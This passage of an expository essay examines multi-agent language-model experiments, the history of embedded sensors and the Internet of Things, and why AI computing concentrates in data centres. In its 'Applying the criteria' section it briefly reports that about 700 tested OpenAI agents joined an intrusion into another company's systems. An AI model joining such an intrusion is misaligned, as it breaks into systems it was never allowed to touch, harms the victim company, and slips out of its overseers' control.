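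In other ways Moltbook resembled human sites. As a post aged, new comments became rarer at about the same rate as on Twitter, and a few posts got most of the attention. This suggests that similar forces shape both kinds of site, but it is not evidence of a shared mind, because people produce the same patterns without one.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that social behaviour among agents, if it exists, looks very different from human conversation. If so, the shallow threads on Moltbook are only weak evidence against a collective mind. *Superminds Test* (2026) measured results instead, using the researchers' own agents to post tasks on the site. Moltbook's agents together did no better than single leading models on hard reasoning problems. They rarely combined information that different agents held, and they often failed at trivial coordination. The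 main reason was that most posts got no reply. The test shows that putting agents in one place is not enough to produce collective intelligence, but it leaves open what they could do if they were better organised.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Under controlled conditions, agents can reach agreement without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. At each step, a program picked two agents at random. Each chose a letter from the same list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its own last five games, but the researchers never told it that it belonged to a larger group.

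Early on, most pairs failed to match. Then one letter became more common, and by about the fifteenth round the whole group was using it. This happened with three of the four models, while the oldest took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The convention is a clear case of emergence, because the rules favoured no letter and didn't reward agreement across the group.

The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. When the only choices were Q and M, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of first games, no different from chance. By the third game, the figure was 56.3%. The bias came from how the model reacted to a run of failures. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing each agent alone on its first choice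 would not have revealed this bias.

Once a group had a convention, the group kept it indefinitely unless somebody interfered. The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert the rest, depending on the model and the letter.

### A guessing game for ten agents

Agreement helps when everybody should do the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road, but other tasks require members to do different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten agents such a task. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 57, ten agents that think alike and name the same number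 can never hit it, because their total is always a multiple of ten. They would succeed if three said 5 and seven said 6.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups got only the rules. In another third, each agent also got a persona, with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the rest, the agents got personas and a request to think about what the other agents might do.

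To find out whether a group had structure beyond its members, Riedl used a relative of the whole-minus-sum measure that applied to two nodes copying each other. V is the error in the group's total, and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' separate guesses, adjusted for the target:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + ... + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

Here I is the information that one quantity gives about another. When S is above zero, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of the information from each of the ten guesses alone.

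After correction for bias, S was typically above zero under all three sets of instructions. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a significance test that 5% would pass by chance, so the evidence for the effect comes from pooling hundreds of groups.

Only the groups asked to think about others settled into stable, coordinated behaviour, and their agents had the most distinct roles. Yet these groups did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Riedl did not compare the groups with a single agent, which might do better. Given the same feedback, one agent can find any number from 1 to 100 in at most seven guesses by halving the range each time. In preliminary trials, each extra member cut a group's odds of success by about 8%, so groups of 15 had little more than a third of the odds of groups of three.

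Riedl warns against reading consciousness into these results, since the same kind of structure appears in very simple systems.

### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget. The table shows average success rates for a single agent, a team under an orchestrator, and a team whose members debate directly with one another.

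| Task | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read company filings while another searches the news, but making an object in Minecraft does not. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and makes the object. In the team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the materials and a third made the object, though only the last job needed doing separately. The messages between them used up computing that a single agent would have spent on the task.

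Messages between agents also lose context. A single agent can draw on its whole history, up to the limit of its context window, but an agent in a team has only what the others chose to pass on, and it may need a detail they left out.

Errors spread most easily when nobody checks the work. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents, whose outputs a program joined together, compared with 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

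Adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough, since the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results. The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but companies often add agents because they want to use more computing on a problem.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that a team's efficiency rises with the first few agents, levels off and then falls as more are added. The title refers to a classic book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. If every agent talks to every other, a team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 communicating pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 agents and 1,225 for 50.

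### General intelligence as a patchwork

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this a patchwork AGI, and it would come about through division of labour:

1. Companies build many specialised agents, because the strongest models cost more than most tasks are worth.
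2. Shared protocols let these agents find one another and exchange work.
3. An agent that can't complete a task splits it up and passes each piece to an agent with the right skills or tools.
4. Orchestrators or market prices steer work towards the agents that do it best.
5. As more agents join, the network can complete more kinds of task, until it covers everything that people can routinely do.

In one example, AI agents work together on a financial report. One agent directs the work, another finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. The first agent then combines the results.

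This could happen gradually or, if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator, suddenly. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would recognise it right away. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems in many subjects that no single member can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

People could also be part of the patchwork, doing physical jobs or narrow expert tasks while the agents set the objectives. This would reverse the Internet Scenario, in which Vinge expected people to supply most of the judgement.

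The results on financial analysis support the mechanism, because teams there did far better than a single agent with the same tools. The 45% threshold counts against it, because if teams help most when their members are weak, their advantage will shrink as single models improve. A patchwork can be the first general intelligence only if it reaches that level before any single model does. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours, and single models have improved a good deal since. The patchwork remains more plausible if the best models stay expensive, because there would still be plenty of work for cheap specialists.

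### Copies make the same mistakes

Agents may be copies of one model, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage because copies are less likely to work against one another. But copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each answer 80% of questions correctly and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all go wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, and adding more such copies doesn't improve that.

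Real agents probably fall somewhere between acting as one mind and acting independently. In the naming game, copies of one model that could choose from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly started with A. This shared bias made agreement easy, but similar biases would be a serious weakness in a group whose members had to check one another's work. Mixing models from different companies should help, though models trained on much the same web text may still share some errors.

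### Applying the criteria

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested exchanged over 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company's systems, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The table applies the four criteria to this case and the others.

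| Group | Common goal? | Shared memory? | Better than its best member? | Survives replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | No | Old posts, which agents rarely build on | No | The site does, but it has no goal to keep |
| Naming game | Only within each pair | No | Does not apply | Not tested |
| Guessing groups | Yes | Only the feedback | Not tested | Not tested |
| Teams with an orchestrator | Yes, from the user | Partly, through the orchestrator | On some tasks | Not tested |
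| Agents in the July incident | For about 700 of them | A message board | Unknown | Unknown |
| Patchwork AGI (hypothetical) | Not necessarily | Partly | Yes, by definition | Probably |

A patchwork of AI agents could be generally intelligent without being one agent. If prices direct the work, each agent can pursue its owner's interests, just as traders in a market pursue their own. Tomašev and colleagues accept this and describe such an AGI as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

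Agents should be easier to replace than people. A new copy of a model that gets the old copy's notes can continue the work with little disruption, so a group's survival depends mainly on which agent keeps the notes. In a team with an orchestrator, the orchestrator usually keeps them. It also holds the goal, divides up the work and decides when to stop. The existing groups that come closest to acting as one agent therefore look more like one capable agent with assistants than like a network that has woken up.

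## What did embedded processors become instead?

Manufacturers have put processors into ordinary objects about as eagerly as Vinge expected, and many of the newer ones can reach a network, but they show no sign of becoming a digital Gaia. A typical one measures something simple, sends the figure to a company's servers and switches itself off. It does so little partly because a small battery can't power much more, and partly because the people who first planned such devices did not want them to think.

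### Weiser's tabs, pads and boards

Mark Weiser of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 for a future in which computers inside everyday objects replace the personal computer. His 1991 article *The Computer for the 21st Century* argued that the most profound technologies disappear from notice, and that computers should too. People who can read take in a street sign without noticing that they are reading. A factory around 1900 had one engine that drove dozens of machines through shafts and pulleys, but by 1991 a typical car had 22 electric motors and 25 solenoids (electromagnets that push or pull a rod), and drivers paid them no attention.

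Weiser's laboratory built computers in three sizes. Tabs, about an inch across, included the active badge, which was first developed at an Olivetti laboratory in Cambridge and broadcast its wearer's identity to receivers around the building. Doors opened only for the right badge, telephone calls were forwarded to whichever room the recipient was in, and appointment diaries were filled in automatically. Pads were the size of a sheet of paper, and Weiser meant people to treat them like scrap paper, picking up whichever was nearest. Boards were wall displays with electronic chalk, and researchers used two of them to draw together across the Atlantic. After counting the labels, notes, clocks and book spines in an ordinary room, Weiser set a target of hundreds of computers per room.

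Weiser was explicit that this required no advance in AI. For example, if several people with badges are in one room, they are probably having a meeting, and its subject is probably whatever files are open on the room's display. In the ordinary day he imagined for the article, the alarm clock offers coffee and can recognise only the words "yes" and "no". He wrote that the power of the devices "emerges from the interaction of all of them", which sounds a little like the digital Gaia, but the result he had in mind was a pleasant place to work. He wanted computers that people could ignore, so a superhuman being that emerged from them would have been a failure by his standard.

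Weiser expected ubiquitous computing to become the dominant way of using computers within 20 years. By 2011 people were buying smartphones instead. A smartphone requires constant attention and its owner carries it everywhere, whereas Weiser had considered a pad a failure if people had to carry it around. His forecast was much more accurate for the computers in light switches, thermostats and ovens, which he had mentioned only in passing.

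### Smart dust

Kristofer Pister's group at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to build computers too small to see easily, with a sensor, a processor, a power supply and a means of communication in one cubic millimetre (Warneke, Last and colleagues, 2001, *Smart Dust*). They hoped to scatter these "motes" from aircraft and use them to track insects and monitor crops. *Smart Dust* ends with the prediction that people would one day program "even the insects and the dust", which Vinge quoted in his 2010 notes on technology and populism.

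The mote they had built took up 63 cubic millimetres, about the volume of a cube 4 millimetres on each side, and ran on a hearing-aid battery. It had no working sensor, so it produced random-looking numbers in place of readings. To send a 1, it tilted a tiny mirror so that a beam of light from a base station bounced straight back, and to send a 0, it left the mirror askew. This took very little energy because the base station supplied the light. But without its own light, a mote could communicate only with the station. To communicate with each other, motes would have needed lasers and mirrors to aim the beams.

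*New Directions* (2017) reports that practical motes shrank from about a dozen cubic centimetres to roughly a cubic millimetre in fifteen years, but the market was disappointing. In his talk slides, *Synthetic Insects*, Pister (2016) recalled a forecast of 8.1 billion dollars a year for wireless sensor networks by 2007. He counted about 100 start-ups and a billion dollars of venture capital between 2000 and 2010, with "almost no success stories". He blamed the difficulty of making a low-power network reliable. His own company, Dust Networks, solved much of that problem by synchronising the nodes' clocks, so that their radios could switch on together, and by hopping between radio channels. Its nodes ran for five to ten years on a battery.

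*Debunking Wireless Sensor Networks Myths* (Martinez, Cano and Vilajosana, 2020) gives a different reason: few people had asked whether customers needed the dense networks that researchers studied. Researchers had published over 100,000 papers on sensor networks by 2019, and the most cited ones assumed hundreds or thousands of cheap, cooperating nodes packed closely together. Even for parking, which looked like an ideal use, a city would have to pay for a sensor in every space, and drivers already fill the spaces by circling the block. A few cameras can show whether a street is nearly full. On a farm, the profit from one plant would not cover the cost of a device to monitor it.

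Both explanations are probably right, since a product can be unreliable and also have few buyers. One of the exceptions Martinez and colleagues describe is WirelessHART, a standard for meters in oil and chemical plants. The meters sit every few metres along the pipes, so each can relay its neighbours' packets. But even these meters cooperate only as routers do, passing packets on without combining or analysing the readings.

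### Tags and a trillion pins

Kevin Ashton started with the problem of keeping track of goods in shops. He was working on radio-frequency identification (RFID), in which a reader's radio signal powers a cheap tag, which sends back an identifying number. In RFID Journal's *That 'Internet of Things' Thing* (2009), he recalled giving a presentation titled "Internet of Things" at Procter & Gamble in 1999. He complained that computers depended on people for nearly all their data, and that people have little time or patience for recording what is on a shelf. If computers could gather the data themselves, companies could count everything and find out when it needed replacing.

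The tags stayed cheap because they contained almost nothing. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *The Origin of the Internet of Things*, researchers wanted the smallest possible chip, so they kept the data about each object on the Internet. This is the opposite of Vinge's rule that reality should be its own database. His boxes would send their own descriptions to nearby boxes, while Ashton's carry only a number that a computer has to look up. Ashton's design won, and in *RAIN Q&A with Kevin Ashton* (2015) the RAIN RFID Alliance, a trade body, claimed that its industry had connected more than 15 billion things, more than all other networked devices combined.

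In 2009 Hewlett-Packard announced the largest plan of all, the Central Nervous System for the Earth. The company would spread up to a trillion pushpin-sized sensors across the planet over ten years, according to Scientific American's *The Omnipotence Machines*. Slides by Hewlett-Packard (2010) compared cloud computing (computing in distant data centres) to a brain that was "blind, deaf and numb", and the sensors were to supply its senses. Hempel (2010), in *Sensor overload*, described a promise of ten seconds' warning before an earthquake, though the first customer was the oil company Shell, which wanted to find oil. According to Hart Energy, Shell had in mind a wireless system with a million channels.

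The project did produce a remarkably sensitive accelerometer. *A brief test of the Hewlett-Packard MEMS seismic accelerometer* reports that a prototype tested at a US Geological Survey laboratory could detect the faint, slow trembling of the ground caused by ocean waves. But the prototype was an assembly of separate electronic parts rather than a pushpin-sized device, and the trillion sensors were never deployed. A trillion is almost fifty times the number of connected devices in the world today.

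### How many devices there are

Chip companies sell roughly 30 billion microcontrollers a year, by industry estimates. A microcontroller, the usual kind of embedded processor, is a processor with its memory on the same chip. A new car can contain dozens. The sales figure includes chips that never join a network.

Counts of connected devices vary much more. The research firm IoT Analytics found 18.5 billion in 2024, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). For the end of 2025, IoT Analytics (2026) gives 21.1 billion, 45% of them in businesses. The firm normally leaves out phones, tablets, computers and RFID tags, and it counts a gateway as one device however many sensors are behind it. *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026) gives only a little over 4 billion for 2025. It covers what network operators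 can charge for, so it probably leaves out the many devices that use home Wi-Fi.

In 2010 and 2011 the equipment makers Ericsson and Cisco each forecast 50 billion connected devices by 2020, including phones and computers. Counted the same way, the world had about 22 billion in 2020, and roughly half of those were phones, tablets and computers. IoT Analytics, which uses a narrower definition, expects its count to pass 50 billion only by 2035.

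The forecasters were wrong more about the date than the direction, and a digital Gaia would hardly have needed the other 28 billion devices. The kind of device matters more than the number. Transforma Insights (2026) expects the largest groups in 2035 to be inventory devices, mainly electronic price labels on shop shelves, and audio-visual equipment such as televisions and smart speakers. Price labels display information but don't sense their surroundings.

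### Inside a room sensor

A typical battery-powered sensor that measures a bedroom's temperature for a heating system has one chip. The chip holds a processor, a radio, about a megabyte of permanent storage and about 256 kilobytes of working memory, which isn't enough space for a single photograph from a phone.

Once a minute, a timer turns on the processor, which reads the temperature and puts it in a packet of about 50 bytes. The temperature takes up two bytes, and most of the rest is addresses, counters and a code that proves the packet is genuine. The radio sends the packet and waits for an acknowledgement, and then everything except the timer shuts down. The whole job takes six or seven milliseconds, so the sensor is asleep about 99.99% of the time and awake for about ten hours in ten years.

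The packet goes first to a device with mains power, such as a hub or a smart plug. Under Thread, a home radio standard introduced in 2014, battery-powered devices communicate only through such a "parent" and never directly with one another, as Martinez and colleagues point out. The parent passes the packet to the home's Internet router, which sends it to the heating company's servers. Software there stores the reading, compares it with the schedule and, if the room is too cold, sends a command to the boiler. The owner's phone gets the temperature from the same servers, and a command from the phone may travel hundreds of kilometres to reach a boiler in the same home.

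The sensor on the bedroom window may come from another company. It detects that the window is open, which is information the heating system needs, but sends this to different servers. The two sensors may be a metre apart and never exchange a packet. Martinez and colleagues write that an Internet connection is the only essential requirement for a device of this kind, and that any collaboration will most likely happen in the cloud.

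Makers have practical reasons to connect devices through their own servers. Home routers normally block connections from outside, so a phone at the office can't reach the boiler directly, but both can reach a server. Servers also let a company improve its software in one place, charge a subscription and collect data. But many thermostats can follow their schedule without the Internet, and some systems keep everything inside the house. Smart electricity meters also send their readings out of the house, but to the utility instead of the maker.

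### What a coin cell can pay for

A common coin cell stores 225 milliamp-hours at 3 volts:

0.225 A × 3,600 s × 3 V ≈ 2,400 joules

Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so a device that must run that long on one cell can use an average of 7.6 microwatts (millionths of a watt). A small indicator light would drain the cell in about three days.

The bedroom sensor fits this budget. Its chip uses about 4.5 microwatts in sleep mode. Each message takes about a tenth of a millijoule, including waking up and waiting for a reply, which adds 1.7 microwatts at one message a minute. Running a small neural network takes much more energy. One that can pick out a few spoken words needs around three million multiplications for each second of sound. If each multiplication uses a nanojoule on an ordinary microcontroller, that is 3 millijoules per second of sound.

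| Job | Energy each time | Average power | Life of a coin cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping, with one message a minute | 0.1 mJ per message | 6.2 microwatts | 12 years |
| Checking every second of sound for a word | 3 mJ | 3,000 microwatts | 9 days |
| Sending every second of sound by radio | 15 mJ | 15,000 microwatts | Under 2 days |

Specialised chips can run such a network on a tenth of the energy or less, but they would still use up the cell within months.

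In 2001 Warneke and colleagues estimated that a mote could carry out about 1,000 simple operations with the energy needed to send one bit, and concluded that designers should calculate more and send less. The table supports this for sound, since recognising a word takes a fifth as much energy as sending the recording. But a temperature reading is only two bytes, too small to be worth compressing. Intelligence therefore saves energy only in devices that collect bulky data, and mostly when there is just enough of it to decide what to send. Learning would use even more energy, because calculating how to correct the weights takes about twice as much computation as making the guess.

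Taking energy from the surroundings helps only a little. Warneke and colleagues put the yield of indoor light at 1 to 10 millijoules a day for each square millimetre of solar cell. A cell one centimetre square would supply between 1 and 12 microwatts, about the same as the coin cell. Nobody would have to change the battery, but there still wouldn't be enough power to run a mind.

These limits don't apply to a refrigerator or a television, which can draw several watts from the wall. Cost and purpose are better explanations there. A manufacturer that sells a million refrigerators saves a million dollars by choosing a chip that is a dollar cheaper, and the refrigerators cool just as well.

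### Rival standards and abandoned devices

For years buyers had to choose between brands whose devices could not communicate with each other. Zigbee and Z-Wave, two early radio standards for the home, did similar jobs but were incompatible. A Zigbee network can hold over 65,000 devices, while a Z-Wave network can hold only about 250. Even so, there were more than 100 million Z-Wave devices by 2019, according to the Z-Wave Alliance's own figures. Martinez and colleagues take this as a sign that nobody minded the limit.

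Matter, a standard that Apple, Google, Amazon, Samsung and many other companies introduced in 2022, gives commands such as "on" or "heat to 20 degrees" the same form whichever company made the device. The commands can travel over Wi-Fi, Ethernet or Thread without leaving the house. One device can belong to several companies' systems at once, and an owner can link a switch directly to a lamp. This removed an obstacle to the bedroom sensor and the window sensor working together. But somebody still has to set up each link, many older devices need a bridge, and makers often keep their extra features in their own apps. Matter also standardises only the messages devices exchange, and doesn't give them a common goal or a way to learn from the results.

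Vinge was right to expect trouble with power and dead nodes, but he did not mention that a company can disable a node that still works. In 2016 Nest, a maker of smart thermostats that then belonged to Google's parent company, shut down the servers behind the Revolv home hub, and the hub, which had cost 300 dollars, stopped working. In October 2025 Google ended support for its first two generations of Nest thermostats. Owners can still control the heating from the dial on the wall, but not from the app. In 2024 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission looked up 184 connected products, and for almost nine in ten they could not find out how long the maker would supply software updates. Devices without updates also become easier to hijack.

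Maintenance grows with the number of devices, however cheap each one is. If the trillion pushpins had each needed a new battery every ten years, people would have had to change 100 billion batteries a year. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for about four million people, not counting travel. Hewlett-Packard planned to extend battery life with solar panels or similar devices, but sensors also drift out of calibration and break. The computer scientist Deborah Estrin told Scientific American at the time that "you don't just strew them around". Martinez and colleagues report that academic trials needed so much expert labour that deployment often cost far more than it returned.

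### Where embedded processors succeeded

Most of the successes came where somebody already needed the measurement. Utilities have installed more than a billion smart meters, which remove the need to send people to read dials and let prices vary with the time of day. A shop assistant can wave a reader along a rail and count hundreds of tagged garments in seconds, which is close to what Ashton promised.

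Cars are the closest thing to a small digital Gaia. Hewlett-Packard described the modern car as a closed system of networked sensors and microcontrollers. In electronic stability control, one sensor measures how far the driver has turned the steering wheel and another measures how fast the car is actually turning. If the two don't match because the car is skidding, a processor brakes individual wheels to straighten it, faster than any driver could. The embedded processors exchange readings with others nearby and act on the physical world without waiting for a person or a distant server. They can do this because one manufacturer designed the whole network, the car supplies the power, and engineers chose the goal in advance, conditions that are hard to reproduce across a city.

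Phones took over much of the work planned for scattered sensors. Peter Hartwell, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, had imagined measuring traffic with a pushpin every 16 feet along a highway, or about 20,000 for every 100 kilometres. Drivers' phones now supply the same information, and highway departments don't have to install anything. Since 2020 Google has also used the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes and warn people further away. Owners charge their phones every night and replace them every few years, which solves the problems of power and maintenance. In both cases, though, the phones send their data to a company's servers for analysis.

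### Ubiquitous law enforcement

Weiser noted in 1991 that hundreds of computers per room, all able to sense people nearby, could make earlier totalitarianism look like "sheerest anarchy". The forecaster Saffo (1997), writing in *Sensors*, expected a world of cameras "aimed at everything everywhere, watched over by machines", with people only occasionally looking at the pictures. In a 2005 talk, Vinge described a scenario called "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", which he had first presented in 1996. He thought it needed only a few more years of better hardware and some "spectacular (and malignant)" improvements in software, and he found it much less mysterious than the Singularity. He was using it in *Rainbows End* to explain how secret police could plausibly beat hackers.

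Much of the hardware for that scenario is now in place, though companies own most of it. In Weiser's story, a woman looks out of a window that displays her neighbours' comings and goings as anonymous tracks, because privacy conventions and slow networks rule out video. Doorbell cameras now record such video. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and selling data about their driving, which insurers then used to set prices. The company settled. Electricity meter readings can also reveal people's routines, since use rises when they come home and falls when they go to bed. In 2018 an American appeals court ruled that a city's collection of readings every fifteen minutes was a search under the constitution, though a reasonable one.

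Weiser hoped that cryptography, if designers included it from the start, would keep such data private. Many devices now encrypt what they send. This protects the bedroom sensor's readings from a neighbour with a radio, but not from the company that receives them, because it has the key. Storing everyone's readings on a few companies' servers does nothing to produce a digital Gaia, but it makes Vinge's police scenario much easier to carry out, because an investigator can get the readings from one company instead of from each thermostat.

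Enforcement has lagged well behind observation. Police can demand or buy many of these records, but they still have to find the suspect and go to court. In Vinge's scenario, taken literally, the objects themselves would enforce the law, and a car might prevent its driver from speeding. The European Union has required a mild version of this in all new cars since July 2024. The car gets the speed limit from a camera or a map and warns the driver when they exceed it, but the driver can override the system or turn it off for the journey.

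## Why is machine intelligence concentrated in data centres?

Both of Vinge's network scenarios spread the thinking over a huge number of machines, but the most capable AI systems run in data centres, and companies usually train each one at a single site or a few. Engineers face the choice Vinge saw in the novel *Ventus* between "big iron" and many small computers. So far big iron has been clearly better for training large models, but small computers are more competitive for running them.

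### Power and ownership

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI site in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. The same power could run 136 trillion sensors of the kind that must last ten years on a coin cell. The next largest sites were SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824.

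The institute's researchers estimate these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. They expect about 80% of the figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity. Epoch AI also reports that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

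The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. Much of this electricity goes to ordinary work such as storing files and showing web pages. New Carlisle alone would use about 11 terawatt-hours a year, including cooling, if its computers ran at full power and cooling added a fifth to their consumption.

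Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone has about a quarter of what chip makers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and Anthropic get nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's total.

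Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its location or use. The largest site at the end of 2025 had less than 2% of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15%, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half.

### A million microcontrollers

A model's weights have to be in memory before it can run. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, which is enough. Manufacturers sell a million microcontrollers every 18 minutes, and a million with one megabyte of memory each could together store the model.

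Using the model would be much harder than storing it. If it had 100 layers, each layer would have 10 billion weights on 10,000 microcontrollers and pass roughly 30,000 numbers to the next. At one byte each, those numbers would take about a second to send over a typical low-power home radio, which sends 250 kilobits a second. Every token has to go through all 100 layers in order, which would take at least 100 seconds. An answer of 75 words, or about 100 tokens, would take almost three hours.

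That is a very generous estimate, because the 10,000 chips within a layer would also have to exchange numbers while competing for the same radio channels. In a data centre, chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers exchange tens (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

### Many answers from one reading

Data-centre hardware has another advantage once a model has many users. The simplest kind of model uses every weight once to produce a token. The eight B200 chips can read about 64 terabytes a second from memory, so reading a terabyte of weights takes them 16 milliseconds. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per weight, takes less than 0.06 milliseconds at top speed. With one user, the chips therefore spend over 99% of their time waiting for memory.

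If a hundred people are using the model at once, the server can put their requests in one batch. It reads each weight once and uses it for all hundred answers:

time per step ≈ the larger of (reading time) and (number of users × arithmetic time for one)

Cruz's *Orion-100B* puts the price of renting eight B200 chips in mid-2026 at about 50 dollars an hour.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost of a million tokens |
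|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | $217 |
| 100 | 64 | $2.17 |
| 1,000 | 18 | $0.77 |

Batching up to a few hundred users doesn't slow anyone down. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the model's weights, so each user waits longer and the savings shrink. Real savings are smaller than those in the table because the server also has to store and read each user's conversation separately. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes a single user cheaper to serve and further reduces the savings from batching.

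Batching works only if many requests reach the same place at about the same time. A phone or a thermostat usually has one user, so it doesn't benefit from batching. A shared server can also stay busy all night with requests from other time zones, while a household's own server would mostly sit idle.

### Exchanging updates

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and the standard method requires them to communicate constantly. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. At every step, the groups average the corrections each has computed from its text, so that all the copies stay identical.

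For a model with 10 billion weights, one set of corrections at two bytes per weight comes to 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it takes about 27 minutes over a good home connection (100 megabits a second) and 0.4 seconds between servers in an AI data centre at a normal speed (400 gigabits a second). Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about five years on the home connection and 11 hours in the data centre.

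Larger models would take longer to train over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second and calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years to train.

The copies also have to wait for one another, so one faulty chip can stop all the rest. According to Avraham and colleagues' summary, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Meta owned the chips, so it could replace a faulty one and restart from a saved version of the model. Volunteers who turn off their computers whenever they like would interrupt such a run every few minutes.

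### Why volunteers could search for aliens

Volunteers had been lending their computers to science for years before anyone tried to train a language model on volunteers' machines. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, ran from 1999 to 2020, looked for signs of alien technology in recordings from radio telescopes. It cut the recordings into pieces of about a third of a megabyte. A home computer in 1999 needed many hours to search one piece, but it needed no information about the others. If the owner switched the computer off for good, the project sent that piece to somebody else.

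Folding@home simulates how proteins move and fold, which helps researchers look for drugs. Its scientists run many short simulations on separate computers and combine the results statistically. At its peak in 2020, when people joined to help with research on Covid-19, it performed 2.4 billion billion operations a second. Epoch AI notes that this was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

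These projects ran on ordinary people's machines, as Vinge's scenarios would, and had plenty of computing power. They succeeded because each task needed little data and hours of calculation. Training is different because each correction depends on the weights that the previous one produced.

### DiLoCo

Training can nevertheless tolerate less communication than the standard method uses. In the method of Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, each site starts with the same model and trains it on its own share of the text for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. Then the sites compare how far each weight has moved:

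average change = (sum of each site's new weight − old weight) / number of sites

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and four sites move it to 0.52, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.60. The average change is 0.06. A second procedure updates the shared model using this change and some of the movement from earlier rounds. Every site then starts again from the result.

Douillard and colleagues trained a model across eight sites with an exchange every 500 steps, which cut communication by a factor of 500. The model predicted text slightly better than one trained by the standard method with the same amount of computing, but their largest model had only 400 million weights. Later research cited by Epoch AI found that going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI extrapolates from this to estimate that training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much computing as training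 an equally good model centrally.

Compression reduces communication further. For *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each of those took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, which cut a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each site recorded the changes it had left out and added them to later rounds.

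Both methods still require every site to hold the whole model. The alternative is to give each computer only a few of the layers, as in the imaginary network of microcontrollers. Avraham and colleagues did this over the Internet by making the data that passes between layers about a hundred times smaller. Memory limits can be eased in other ways. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights on 16 separate graphics chips, each with 48 gigabytes of memory.

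### The largest runs over the Internet

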